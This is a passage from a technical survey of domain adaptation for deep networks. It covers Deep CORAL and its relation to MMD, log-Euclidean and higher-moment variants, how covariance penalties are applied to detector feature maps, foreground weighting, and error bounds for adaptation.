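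*Deep CORAL* reports results on the six shifts between the three domains of Office-31, using a network of the AlexNet type. Average accuracy was 70.1% without adaptation, 70.6% with Deep Domain Confusion, 71.3% with a Deep Adaptation Network and 72.1% with Deep CORAL. Sun and Saenko penalised only one layer of the Deep Adaptation Network to make the comparison direct. Long and colleagues had already reported 72.9% with three penalised layers, which is higher than Deep CORAL's accuracy.

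Most of Deep CORAL's gain came from two of the six shifts. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points when the network was adapted from Amazon to webcam images, and by 3.0 points from Amazon to DSLR images. Between webcam and DSLR images, the unadapted network was already above 95% in both directions, and the gains were 0.2 and 0.3 points.

Sun and Saenko placed the penalty on fc8, the last layer, which has one output for each of the 31 classes. This keeps the estimate manageable, because a batch of 128 images has to determine only 496 distinct covariance entries, compared with over eight million for fc7. Using the last layer also makes the penalty directly sensitive to label shift. Suppose a perfect classifier outputs 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else, and the share of pedestrians rises from one in ten to four in ten, as in the earlier example. The variance of this output then rises from 0.09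 to 0.24, so the loss is positive even though every prediction is right.

"Deep CORAL" set the penalty's weight so that the classification loss and the CORAL loss were roughly equal at the end of training. It also trained a network on the Amazon-to-webcam shift with the weight at zero, and the covariance distance ended up at least 100 times larger than with the penalty. The penalty did not always fall during training, so its main effect may have been to stop the two domains' features from moving further apart as the network specialised in the source.

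### CORAL as a form of MMD

*Deep CORAL* describes the penalty as similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel. The relation is in fact almost an identity. Take the kernel $k(x,y)=(x\cdot y)^2$ and write out the square:

$$(x\cdot y)^2=\Big(\sum_j x_j y_j\Big)^2=\sum_{j,k}(x_jx_k)(y_jy_k).$$

The right-hand side is an inner product between two lists, one with every product $x_jx_k$ and one with every product $y_jy_k$. The representation $\varphi(x)$ behind this kernel is therefore the matrix $xx^\top$. Its mean embedding is the average of $xx^\top$, and if the features have mean zero, that average is the covariance matrix. So if we centre the features separately in each domain,

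$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the CORAL loss without the factor $1/(4d^2)$.

For $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, the average of the kernel $(x\cdot x')^2$ over two independent source vectors is 4² + 1² = 17. The target average is also 17, and the average across domains is 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8. The squared MMD is therefore 17 + 17 − 2 × 8 = 18, which matches the earlier result.

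The two losses differ slightly for finite samples because the covariance formula divides by $n-1$ and the MMD estimate averages over $n$. With $n$ vectors in each batch, the unscaled CORAL loss is $(n/(n-1))^2$ times the biased squared MMD, or about 1.6% larger for a batch of 128.

*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) proves the uncentred version of this result for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting by matching the Gram matrices of the two images' features. A Gram matrix is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the feature vectors $x$, without the mean subtracted. The paper shows that matching these matrices is equivalent to minimising MMD with a second-order polynomial kernel.

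Sun and colleagues mention a slightly different kernel, $(1+x\cdot y)^2$, which expands to $1+2\,x\cdot y+(x\cdot y)^2$. The constant cancels, and the middle term adds twice the squared distance between the means. Therefore, unlike CORAL, MMD with this kernel responds to a shift of the mean.

### Differences that CORAL misses

Two distributions with equal covariances can still differ in many ways. The next table compares three pairs of distributions for a single channel. The third and fourth moments are the averages of $x^3$ and $x^4$, with the source value first. The last column uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

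| Source and target | CORAL loss | Third moments | Fourth moments | Gaussian MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean 0; normal with mean 1 (variance 1 in both) | 0 | 0 and 4 | 3 and 10 | 0.177 |
| Two points at −1 and 1; standard normal | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 3 | 0.044 |
| {−1, −1, 2}; {1, 1, −2} | 0 | 2 and −2 | 6 and 6 | 0.461 |

The first pair differs only in its mean. The CORAL loss would still be zero if the target were shifted by 100, although a classifier with a fixed threshold would then put every target vector in the same class. The closed-form method avoids this problem by normalising each domain to mean zero before matching the covariances, a step that Deep CORAL dropped.

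In the second pair, both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. For the Gaussian kernel, the average similarity is 0.568 within the source, 0.577 within the target and 0.551 across the two, so the squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.551, or about 0.044. If 1 means "car" and −1 means "background", a threshold at zero separates the source classes with a wide margin on both sides, but in the target it passes through the densest part of the distribution. The difference is subtle even for MMD, and confirming it with the conservative threshold of Gretton and colleagues would take about 550 vectors in each sample.

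The target in the third pair is the source with its sign reversed. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) uses this kind of reversal to show the limits of the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$. The kernel's value stays the same when $x$ becomes $-x$, so it cannot distinguish any distribution from its sign-reversed copy.

### Geodesic and log-Euclidean distances

Researchers have changed how CORAL measures the distance between the two matrices, as well as what it compares. A covariance matrix cannot have a negative variance in any direction, so the valid matrices form only part of the space of all symmetric matrices. Morerio and Murino (2017), in *Correlation Alignment by Riemannian Metric for Domain Adaptation*, treat this part as a curved surface and argue for measuring distance along it, as we do between two cities on the ground. The shortest path along such a surface is called a geodesic.

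The midpoint between $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ illustrates the difference. On a straight line, this midpoint is $\mathrm{diag}(2.5,2.5)$. The product of the two variances, a measure of how much area the data cover, rises from 4 at either end to 6.25 at the midpoint. If we average the logarithms of the variances instead, the midpoint is $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$ and the product remains 4.

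Several geodesic distances exist, and some need matrix inverses, which are expensive for large layers. Morerio and Murino chose the log-Euclidean distance, which is cheaper:

$$L_{\log}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert\log C_S-\log C_T\rVert_F^2.$$

The matrix $\log C$ has the same principal directions as $C$, with the variance along each replaced by its logarithm. In the running example, the variances 4 and 1 have logarithms 1.386 and 0, so the loss is 2 × 1.386²/16, or about 0.24.

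This distance depends on ratios of variances. If every feature becomes ten times larger, the ordinary CORAL loss in the example rises from 1.125 to 11,250, while the log-Euclidean loss remains 0.24. This insensitivity to scale seems a more practical advantage than the curvature itself. But the log-Euclidean loss also gives great weight to directions in which the features hardly vary. For a single channel with variance 0.01 in one sample and 0.0001 in the other, the CORAL loss is about 0.00002 and the log-Euclidean loss is 5.3, even if both variances are only noise. A direction with no variance would make the log-Euclidean loss infinite, so Morerio and Murino add 0.00001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrices.

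They point out that the change makes no difference to the closed-form method, since both distances are zero for exactly the same matrices. It affects only the path that training takes towards a match. They argue that this path should be a geodesic, but training isn't guaranteed to follow one, because it updates the network's weights rather than the covariance matrices, and the task loss also affects those weights.

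In *Deep Domain Adaptation by Geodesic Distance Minimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017), the same log-Euclidean loss appears with an added penalty on the distance between the means. Both papers used Office-31 and AlexNet. Together with *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition*, a small student replication, they provide three further tests of Deep CORAL. The figures are average accuracies in per cent over the six shifts:

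| Experiment | Source-only model | Deep CORAL | Log-Euclidean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep CORAL* | 70.1 | 72.1 | – |
| Morerio and Murino | 58.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70.6 | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* | 58.1 | 55.0 | – |

The log-Euclidean loss beat Deep CORAL by 0.9 points in one experiment and 0.7 in the other. The source-only models, nominally the same network on the same data, differ by as much as 12.5 points. Morerio and Murino say they followed the published instructions but could not reproduce the original baseline. They also used different penalty weights for each shift, from 0.1 to 10 for their own loss, and a developer without target labels could not directly check such choices. In the student replication, Deep CORAL raised accuracy from 43.1% to 49.5% on the Amazon-to-webcam shift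 but lowered it from 94.2% to 74.4% on the webcam-to-DSLR shift.

Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of their loss separately. Matching only the means gave 71.77%, almost the same as Deep CORAL's 71.80%. Matching both means and covariances gave 71.94% with the ordinary distance and 72.87% with the log-Euclidean one. When they matched only the covariances, the distance between the means increased during training, so the blind spot in the first row of the table of pairs occurs in practice.

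Morerio, Cavazza and Murino (2017), in *Minimal-Entropy Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, choose the weight $\lambda$ without target labels. They train with several values and keep the one that gives the lowest-entropy, or most confident, predictions on the target. From photographs of house numbers (SVHN) to handwritten digits (MNIST), accuracy was 68.5% without adaptation, 90.2% with Deep CORAL and 95.2% with their method. They tuned Deep CORAL's weight on target labels because balancing the two losses, as *Deep CORAL* recommends, had worked badly. On two other tasks, their method led Deep CORAL by 0.5 and 3.1 points.

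The theory behind this method is weaker than its results. Morerio and colleagues claim to prove that a network with the lowest source loss and equal covariances also has the lowest possible entropy on the target. Their proof assumes that when the covariances are equal, a classifier that is perfect on the source is also perfect on the target. The pair with two points and a normal distribution is a counterexample, because a classifier can be certain at −1 and 1 but unsure about the many target values near 0. They acknowledge that the converse fails, since a network that assigns every target image to the same class with full confidence also has minimal entropy. Choosing $\lambda$ by the lowest target entropy gave the most accurate network on the SVHN-to-MNIST task with the log-Euclidean loss, but not with the ordinary CORAL loss.

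### Higher moments

If covariances miss too much of the difference between domains, a loss can compare further moments. *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning* (2017) sums the differences between the two domains' central moments at each order. For features confined to a bounded interval, it proves that this sum is a true distance and that two distributions converge as it goes to zero. In practice, the sum includes only the first few orders. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) shows that the sample estimate approaches the true value as the sample size grows, and suggests squaring the differences to get an unbiased version, as with MMD.

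In *HoMM*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) match moments of a single order $p$ at a time. They average every product of $p$ channel values over each domain's batch and penalise the squared difference between the two domains' averages. Order 1 is MMD with a linear kernel, and order 2 is CORAL if the features are centred. They expect orders 3 and 4 to help because a mean and a covariance completely describe a normal distribution, but the features of deep networks are not normally distributed.

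The number of products rises steeply with the order, from about two million at third order to 268 million at fourth order for a layer of 128 channels. To reduce the computation, Chen and colleagues either split the channels into groups and match the products within each group, or match a random selection of products. They report that 1,000 random products were enough for competitive results. They also had to replace the ReLU in the penalised layer, because it outputs so many zeros that most of the products are zero.

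On the Amazon-to-webcam shift with ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 74.4% for order 1 to 79.3%, 87.6% and 89.8% for orders 2, 3 and 4, then fell to 86.6% for order 5 and 80.2% for order 10. Chen and colleagues suspect that a batch is too small to estimate the higher moments accurately. Over all six shifts, accuracy averaged 85.5% with the fourth-order penalty, compared with 78.0% with CORAL and 75.0% without adaptation.

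That lead over CORAL is much larger than any in the AlexNet experiments, but there are some reasons to doubt it. Chen and colleagues re-ran several of the older penalties in their own set-up, with most of ResNet-50 frozen, and got 75.8% for Deep Domain Confusion, while Long and colleagues had reported 78.3% for the same method on ResNet-50. The new penalty's weight also needed careful tuning. On Office-31 it was 300 for order 3 and 3,000 for order 4, and on digits it was 10,000 for order 3 and 10 million for order 4.

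Matching higher-order moments also doesn't guarantee that lower-order ones match. In the table of pairs, third moments fail to separate the two points from the normal distribution, and fourth moments fail to separate the third pair, because even moments don't change when every feature changes sign. A penalty on fourth moments alone therefore misses a difference that CORAL also misses. *A Class-aware Optimal Transport Approach with Higher-Order Moment Matching* (2024) matches higher-order moments with less computation, and uses them to match target samples to individual source classes.

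### Combining MMD with CORAL

Rahman, Fookes and colleagues (2019), in *On Minimum Discrepancy Estimation for Deep Domain Adaptation*, applied both MMD and CORAL penalties to fc7 and fc8 of AlexNet. Their method averaged 74.6% accuracy on Office-31, compared with 71.6% for Deep CORAL and 71.7% for Deep Adaptation Networks. On Office-Home, a harder collection with 65 classes, the same three methods averaged 48.0%, 42.8% and 43.5%.

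They credit the combination, but their loss also has a third term that rewards confident predictions on the target, and they did not test the terms separately. Residual Transfer Networks, an earlier method that combines MMD with the same kind of confidence term but without CORAL, reached 73.7% in their Office-31 comparison. CORAL can therefore account for at most 0.9 points, and the two networks also differ in other ways.

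In theory, MMD with a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian already detects any difference that CORAL can detect. CORAL could still help during training, because its gradient does not vanish when the covariances are far apart. Testing whether it does would require training the same network with each penalty alone and with both, which Rahman and colleagues did not do.

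## Applying the penalties to feature maps

MMD and CORAL both compare two tables of numbers, with a row for each sample and a column for each feature. The fully connected layers of an image classifier supply such a table directly, because they produce one vector per image. Detectors and segmentation networks work on grids of features until nearly the last layer, so their developers first have to decide what counts as a sample.

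Zhang, Kiran and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-to-Reality domain adaptation for offline 3D object annotation on pointclouds*, faced this choice with PointPillars, a LiDAR detector. PointPillars divides the ground around the vehicle into square cells, summarises the points above each cell as a vector, and processes the resulting grid like an image. The team trained it on labelled scans from CARLA, a driving simulator, with a CORAL penalty that compared these with unlabelled scans from their own vehicle. Their grid reached 50 metres in each direction and had 400 × 400 cells, each 0.25 metres wide. Convolutional layers reduced this to 50 × 50 positions, 2 metres apart, with 256 channels each. At a batch size of 4, that is 2.56 million numbers for each domain.

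### Three tables from one grid

The same numbers fit into a table in at least three ways:

| Conversion | One row of the table | Rows | Columns | Highest possible rank of the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | one scan, averaged over all positions | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| Positions as samples | one position in one scan | 10,000 | 256 | 256 |
| Channels as samples | one channel in one scan | 1,024 | 2,500 | 1,023 |

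Average pooling is closest to what the classification experiments did. It compares whole scans and loses any difference that averages out within a scan. If a channel has the values 0 and 2 at two positions in the source and 1 and 1 in the target, both pooled values are 1, and no kernel can separate them. Pooling also leaves only one vector per scan, so a batch of four scans gives far too few vectors to estimate a 256 × 256 covariance matrix well.

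Treating each position in a feature map as a sample keeps the variation within a scan but discards where each vector came from. This is standard in style transfer. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* contrasts it with the usual practice in domain adaptation, where each image is one sample. A 14 × 14 map, for example, yields 196 samples from a single image. Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler (2021), in *In the light of feature distributions*, justify discarding layout by arguing that colour, strokes and texture do not depend on location. The same argument applies to a scanner that drops points at random, but it applies less well to point density, which depends on location because it falls with distance.

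The large number of rows also makes it practical to compare higher moments as well as covariances. In a toy test with 10,000 samples per distribution, Kalischek and colleagues found that losses based on means and second moments could not align two distributions of different shapes, but a loss using five central moments aligned them well. They match the moments of each channel separately, which avoids the products between channels that make higher moments computationally demanding.

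Neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the same scene, so 10,000 rows from four scans carry less information than 10,000 independent observations. Forty positions on one stretch of road may add little to what four would provide. Even a precise covariance match does not guarantee better accuracy on the target. *BhopalMLS* (2026), which presents a LiDAR dataset of urban scenes, applies closed-form CORAL with each LiDAR point as a sample, using about 2.6 million source vectors and 4.2 million target vectors. The aligned source covariance matched the target almost exactly, with a Frobenius distance of about 0.0001. Yet a classifier trained on the aligned features scored 3.0 to 5.9 points lower on the target in mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes) than the same classifier trained on unaligned features, a drop that too few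 samples cannot explain.

Treating channels as samples reverses the roles of the two axes. Each row holds one channel's response at all 2,500 positions, and the covariance of two positions is high when the same channels respond strongly at both. The penalty therefore compares scene layouts. Suppose a map has three positions in a row and two channels, one for trucks and one for road. A truck covers the left and middle positions in the source, and the middle and right positions in the target:

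- In the source, the truck channel is (1, 1, 0) and the road channel is (0, 0, 1).
- In the target, the truck channel is (0, 1, 1) and the road channel is (1, 0, 0).

Pooling gives the same vector in both domains, and treating positions as samples gives the same three vectors in a different order, so both penalties are zero. With channels as samples, four off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices differ by 1, so the CORAL loss is 4/36, or about 0.11. This loss is nonzero only because the truck is further to the right in one domain than in the other, which is not an error in the network.

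Zhang and colleagues used this conversion, reshaping the map to 256 × 4 rows of 2,500 values. The only reason they give is that CORAL needs a two-dimensional input. Deep-learning libraries commonly store a map with the channels before the grid positions, so a plain reshape produces this table. The covariance cannot have full rank, since 1,024 rows leave at least 1,477 directions with no variance. Full rank requires at least 10 scans per batch instead of 4. The CORAL loss is still defined, but the closed-form method and the log-Euclidean distance would need their usual corrections.

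Sensitivity to layout could help with some differences between domains. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their real scans had an empty shadow around the vehicle, which blocked its own sensors, while the simulated scans had none. That shadow always falls on the same positions. But a penalty sensitive to layout also reacts to which side of the street people park on, so it seems a poor default.

### Why one detector needed a weight of 100 million

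The factor $1/(4d^2)$ in the CORAL loss depends on the number of columns $d$. For $d = 2{,}500$ it is

$$\frac{1}{4\times 2500^2} = 4\times 10^{-8}.$$

Zhang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 10⁸ to balance it against the detector's own losses. Multiplied by the factor $1/(4d^2)$, this gives a weight of 4 on the plain sum of squares, which is ordinary for a loss weight. They also tried 10⁹, or 40 on the plain sum. Because the factor depends on $d$, published weights need this conversion before they can be compared. With positions as samples, $d$ is 256 and the factor is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, so a weight of 4 on the sum would correspond to a penalty weight of about one million.

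The factor of $1/(4d^2)$ only partly explains the large weight, because it multiplies a sum of $d^2$ terms. The loss is a quarter of the average squared difference between corresponding entries of the two covariance matrices, so if every entry differed by 1, it would be 0.25 for any $d$. A weight of 10⁸ makes sense only if most entries barely differ, which is plausible for a bird's-eye grid that is largely empty in both domains. If 100 of the 6.25 million entries differ by 0.1 and the rest agree, the sum is 1, the loss is 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the weighted penalty is 4.

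### One training step

With positions as samples, a training step looks like this:

```
take 4 labelled source scans and 4 unlabelled target scans

map_S = backbone(source scans)       # 4 × 256 × 50 × 50
map_T = backbone(target scans)       # same weights, same shape

task_loss = detection_loss(head(map_S), source labels)

rows_S = map_S with channels moved last, flattened to 10,000 × 256
rows_T = map_T with channels moved last, flattened to 10,000 × 256

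difference = covariance(rows_S) - covariance(rows_T)
penalty = sum of squared entries of difference / (4 × 256²)

total = task_loss + weight × penalty
compute the gradient of total; update backbone and head
```

It is easy to forget to move the channel dimension last before flattening. Without this step, flattening still produces 10,000 rows of 256 numbers, but each row holds values from neighbouring positions rather than the channels of one position. The program runs without an error, and the penalty may well fall during training.

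Using MMD changes only the two lines that come before the total. A full estimate on 10,000 rows per domain takes about 200 million kernel evaluations, so drawing a random subset of positions at each step is sensible. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* instead uses the linear-time estimate for its Gaussian kernel.

The head, which turns the map into boxes and classes, receives no gradient from the penalty. It learns from source scans alone, so the backbone must produce target features that the head can already use.

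### How the features can collapse

Both penalties are zero if the network maps every input to a single point. Only the task loss discourages this, so whether the features collapse this way depends on the weight $\lambda$.

Let a layer have one channel, with source features at $s$ and $-s$ for two equally common classes and target features at $2s$ and $-2s$. The variances are $s^2$ and $4s^2$, so the CORAL loss is $\tfrac{9}{4}s^4$. A fixed logistic classifier has a task loss of $\log(1+e^{-s})$ on the source, which is 0.69 at $s=0$, no better than guessing. Minimising the total gives:

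| $\lambda$ | Best $s$ | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

The features never collapse completely here, because the task loss still has a slope at $s=0$, where the penalty has none. But at $\lambda=100$ the classifier is hardly better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their detector, where a higher CORAL weight made the classification and localisation losses on simulated scans fall more slowly.

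In practice, the classifier is trained too, so the network can lower the CORAL loss without aligning the domains. It can make its features ten times smaller and the next layer's weights ten times larger. This leaves the predictions and the task loss unchanged but divides the CORAL loss by 10,000, even though the target features are still twice as spread out as the source features. A falling penalty is therefore weak evidence that the domains have moved together. A ratio such as $\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F / \lVert C_S\rVert_F$ is better to monitor, since in this example it equals 3 at every scale. MMD has the same problem if the kernel width is fixed, but not if the width is set from each batch's median distance.

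### Layer, batch size and weight

A penalty trains only the layers up to the one it measures. If it is placed early in the network, the gap between domains can reopen in the many layers that follow. A penalty at the end can train nearly all the layers, but the features there are already specialised to the source classes. Wu and colleagues compare the outputs of their segmentation network, while Zhang and colleagues chose the end of the PointPillars backbone because the map is small there. Size matters mainly because they treat channels as samples, which on the original 400 × 400 grid would need a covariance matrix with 25.6 billion entries. Treating positions as samples would need only a 64 × 64 matrix.

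Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran (2025), in *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation*, also penalised the last convolutional layer, arguing that its features are the most abstract. Their detector was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. On photographs of metal parts, mean average precision rose from 74.1 to 80.2 when the images were noisy and from 45.6 to 63.4 when they showed dirt particles, but by only 0.5 points when the brightness changed. They created these disturbances artificially in images from the same dataset, so layout and defect frequency probably differed little between the domains, a favourable condition that is rare in driving data.

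Batch size affects CORAL through sampling noise. If the channels are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, two batches of $n$ vectors from the same distribution have an expected CORAL loss of about $1/(2(n-1))$. This gives 0.17 for four pooled vectors, 0.0005 for 1,024 rows and 0.00005 for 10,000. Correlated positions would raise the last figure. Zhang and colleagues report that their CORAL loss settled at similar values with weights of 10⁸ and 10⁹, and that it seemed smaller with batches of 8 than with batches of 4. Sampling noise would produce both effects. It also encourages collapse, because the network can reduce the noise by shrinking its features even when the domains already match.

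Detectors often train on very small batches. Zheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Cross-domain Object Detection through Coarse-to-Fine Feature Adaptation*, use one image per domain. Pooling would then give one vector per domain, which is too few to compute a covariance. A car may also appear in the source image but not in the target image, so there is nothing to align it with. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep a running average feature vector for each class and domain, update it at each step, and compare these averages instead of features from the current batch alone.

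To set the weight, *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* does not balance the final values of the two losses, as *Deep CORAL* does, but their gradients. It first finds a weight at which both gradients have the same order of magnitude and then adjusts from there. This seems the sounder starting point, since training follows gradients and a large loss can have a tiny one. (How to choose the weight without target labels is a harder question, which belongs with the controlled comparisons.)

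The weight can change during training. Zheng and colleagues start comparing class averages only after 50,000 of their 70,000 training steps, because the comparison relies on predicted target classes, which are unreliable at first. A covariance penalty uses no predictions, so there is less reason to delay it. In the PointPillars experiment, the covariance penalty levelled off within the first several epochs, and Zhang and colleagues recommend short training.

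### Why roads outweigh pedestrians

When each position in a feature map is treated as a sample, all positions have equal weight in the penalty. A pedestrian fits into one of the 2,500 positions in the PointPillars map, so five pedestrians account for 0.2% of the samples in a scene. In camera images, most of the other positions cover road, buildings and sky. Son and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, note that background pixels far outnumber object pixels in Cityscapes.

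Suppose the pedestrian features shift by a distance $\delta$ between the domains and everything else stays the same. The mean feature vector moves by $0.002\,\delta$, so the squared MMD with a linear kernel is $0.000004\,\delta^2$. If the background features shift by $0.01\,\delta$ instead and the pedestrian features stay the same, the squared MMD is about $0.0001\,\delta^2$, which is 25 times larger.

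With a linear kernel, the gradient pushes every source position equally, along the difference between the two means. Pedestrian features therefore move in whatever direction aligns the road features. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of cross-domain detection, describes how background statistics drive the alignment and foreground features drift towards a mean set by the background, which makes them harder to tell apart. A narrow Gaussian kernel reduces this effect somewhat, because nearby vectors then have the most influence on each feature vector.

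One remedy is to compare regions instead of positions. *Deeply Aligned Adaptation for Cross-domain Object Detection* (2020) aligns the features of proposed object regions separately from those of background regions. Labels identify the objects in the source domain, while in the target domain the method accepts a region only if the detector scores it above 0.9. Separate alignment also means that a street with twice as many cars doesn't create a gap just because it has a larger share of foreground.

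*AGuide* (2026) uses regions to measure the gap between drone and vehicle features on bird's-eye-view maps. It cuts out each labelled box, averages the features inside, scales every vector to length 1 and computes the squared MMD with a median kernel width. The scaling also prevents a network from reducing the measured gap by shrinking its features. This works for measurement on a labelled test set, but training on unlabelled target data would need predicted boxes.

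The other remedy keeps every position and changes its weight. For CORAL, this means computing

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-m)(x_i-m)^\top}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $m$ is the weighted mean and $w_i$ is larger for positions that probably show an object. To give five pedestrian positions half the total weight in a map of 2,500, each would need a weight of 499. Half of the covariance would then rest on 20 vectors in a batch of four scans, so a strong correction brings back the noise of a small sample.

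The evidence for weighting comes from adversarial alignment. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Every Pixel Matters*, predict for each pixel whether it belongs to an object and how close it is to the object's centre, and concentrate the alignment there. They report favourable results against earlier methods. Zheng and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they trained the same detector with and without the extra weight. They averaged the strength of the channels at each position, set values below the map's mean to zero, and added the result to a base weight of 1. The figures are mean average precision, except that the middle column covers cars only:

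| Training | Clear weather to fog | Game images to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 20.8 | 35.0 | 33.4 |
| All positions weighted equally | 36.8 | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| Extra weight on likely objects | 37.9 | 43.4 | 39.8 |
| Extra weight and class averages | 38.6 | 43.8 | 41.0 |

Extra weight added 1.1 to 1.5 points, much less than alignment itself did, perhaps because the scheme never gives one position more than twice the weight of another. For people in adaptation between Cityscapes and KITTI, equal weighting lowered precision from 48.1 to 45.8, and the extra weight raised it to 50.5. These are single results without error bars, but they fit the explanation that background can shift pedestrian features in the wrong direction.

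Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to also separate the foreground by class. Using class averages alone improved Zheng and colleagues' results by 0.4 to 1.2 points over equal weighting. *STFAR* (2023), which adapts a detector while it is in use, found that aligning foreground features on corrupted photographs worked better without class information. It attributes this to errors in the predicted classes. Zheng and colleagues expect such errors to affect their averages less, because correct predictions should outnumber wrong ones within each average.

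Detectors use the background, so the alignment should not discard it altogether. In one of Son and Kusari's examples, a detector found three of four vehicles in an image but only one after they masked the road. Blanking out the road inside the network also tended to hurt detection more than blanking out the sky. They conclude that aligning foreground features alone is insufficient, although they measured the features of existing detectors and did not train one with foreground alignment. *Differential Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) emphasises the foreground but keeps the background in the comparison. It defines the foreground as the union of all boxes, labelled in the source and predicted in the target.

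Even a perfect mask would not completely separate foreground features from background features. A deep layer computes each position's vector from a wide area of the image, so a pedestrian's vector already contains some information about the road. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025) identifies the network's pooling operations as a possible source of this mixing. It proposes pooling foreground and background separately, which requires a foreground mask as an additional input.

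All the training remedies need some way to find objects in unlabelled target data, and most rely on the network being adapted. If fog hides a pedestrian from the detector, the pedestrian gets no predicted box, no score above 0.9 and probably little extra weight. Zheng and colleagues keep their base weight of 1 so that a missed object still counts, though only as much as a patch of road.

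## What a small feature gap implies about errors on the target

An alignment penalty makes the feature gap smaller, but developers want fewer errors on target scans. The usual argument that one leads to the other starts from a theorem about classifiers with two classes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H} + e^*$$

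for every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $H$, such as all linear heads on one layer's features. The error rates $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target inputs that $h$ gets wrong.

### The argument for alignment, term by term

Two classifiers from $H$ disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The domain distance $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers in $H$.

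The joint error $e^*$ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in $H$ can reach. (Most papers call it $\lambda$, a letter that also stands for the weight of an alignment penalty.)

The proof is short and easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose $h$ is wrong on 3% of source inputs, and the best joint classifier $h^*$ is wrong on 2% of the source and 4% of the target, so $e^*$ is 6%. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% of inputs. If half the domain distance is 4 points, they disagree on at most 9% of the target. Since $h^*$ is wrong on 4% of the target, $h$ is wrong on at most 13%, which is the sum of its source error (3%), half the domain distance (4 points) and $e^*$ (6%).

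The argument for alignment therefore needs three premises. Training on source labels must make the source error small, the alignment penalty must make the domain distance small, and some classifier must do well in both domains, so that the joint error is small. Held-out source data can confirm the first premise, but the other two are harder to establish.

In principle, one can estimate the domain distance from unlabelled data alone by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The distance is large if the classifier succeeds and zero if it does no better than guessing. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes of classifier, so in practice people approximate it.

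The full theorem also has a sampling term, which grows with the complexity of $H$. For linear heads on 256 channels, with 10,000 unlabelled vectors from each domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 2.9, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 60 million independent vectors per domain. The theorem helps identify what target error depends on, but nobody can use it to calculate a meaningful error rate for a driving network.

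### The version with MMD

MMD can take the place of the domain distance, under an assumption about the loss. Let $\ell(z)$ be the average loss on source inputs whose feature vector is $z$. The average loss on the target can differ from that on the source for two reasons. Some feature vectors may be more common in the target, and the inputs behind a given vector may have different labels there. If we write $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the average losses, then

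$$R_T = R_S + \big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim T}[\ell(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim S}[\ell(z)]\big) + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the extra loss that comes from the change in labels, averaged over the target features. The bracket compares the averages of one function over two distributions, which is what MMD bounds by definition. If $\ell$ is one of the kernel's functions and has length at most $B$, then

$$R_T \le R_S + B\cdot\mathrm{MMD} + \eta.$$

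In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath prove a more general bound that includes this one as a special case. They too have to assume that $\ell$ belongs to a known family of functions.

That assumption excludes the error rate, because a classifier's 0-1 loss generally jumps at its decision boundary, while every function in a Gaussian kernel's function space is smooth. The bound therefore applies to a smooth loss, and it limits the error rate only if that loss never falls below the 0-1 loss.

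The constant $B$ can also be large. A loss that rises from 0 to 1 over a tenth of the kernel width has a length of at least 10, so an MMD of 0.05 would still allow the average loss to rise by 0.5. A falling MMD does not always tighten the bound either. With a linear kernel and a loss linear in the features, if the MMD falls only because the network has shrunk its features and the head has compensated, $B$ rises by the same factor.

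### The term that needs target labels

Both versions end in a term that can't be computed without target labels, $e^*$ in one and $\eta$ in the other. As is common, Zhang states the bound and then describes the joint error as "expected to be negligibly small and can be disregarded". Disregarding it may be reasonable when the features are fixed, but an alignment penalty changes them.

For a trained feature extractor, the relevant class contains only the classifiers built on its features. Johansson and colleagues point out that moving to this smaller class can never increase the domain distance or decrease the joint error. Training therefore pushes down the source error and the domain distance, while the joint error may grow unobserved.

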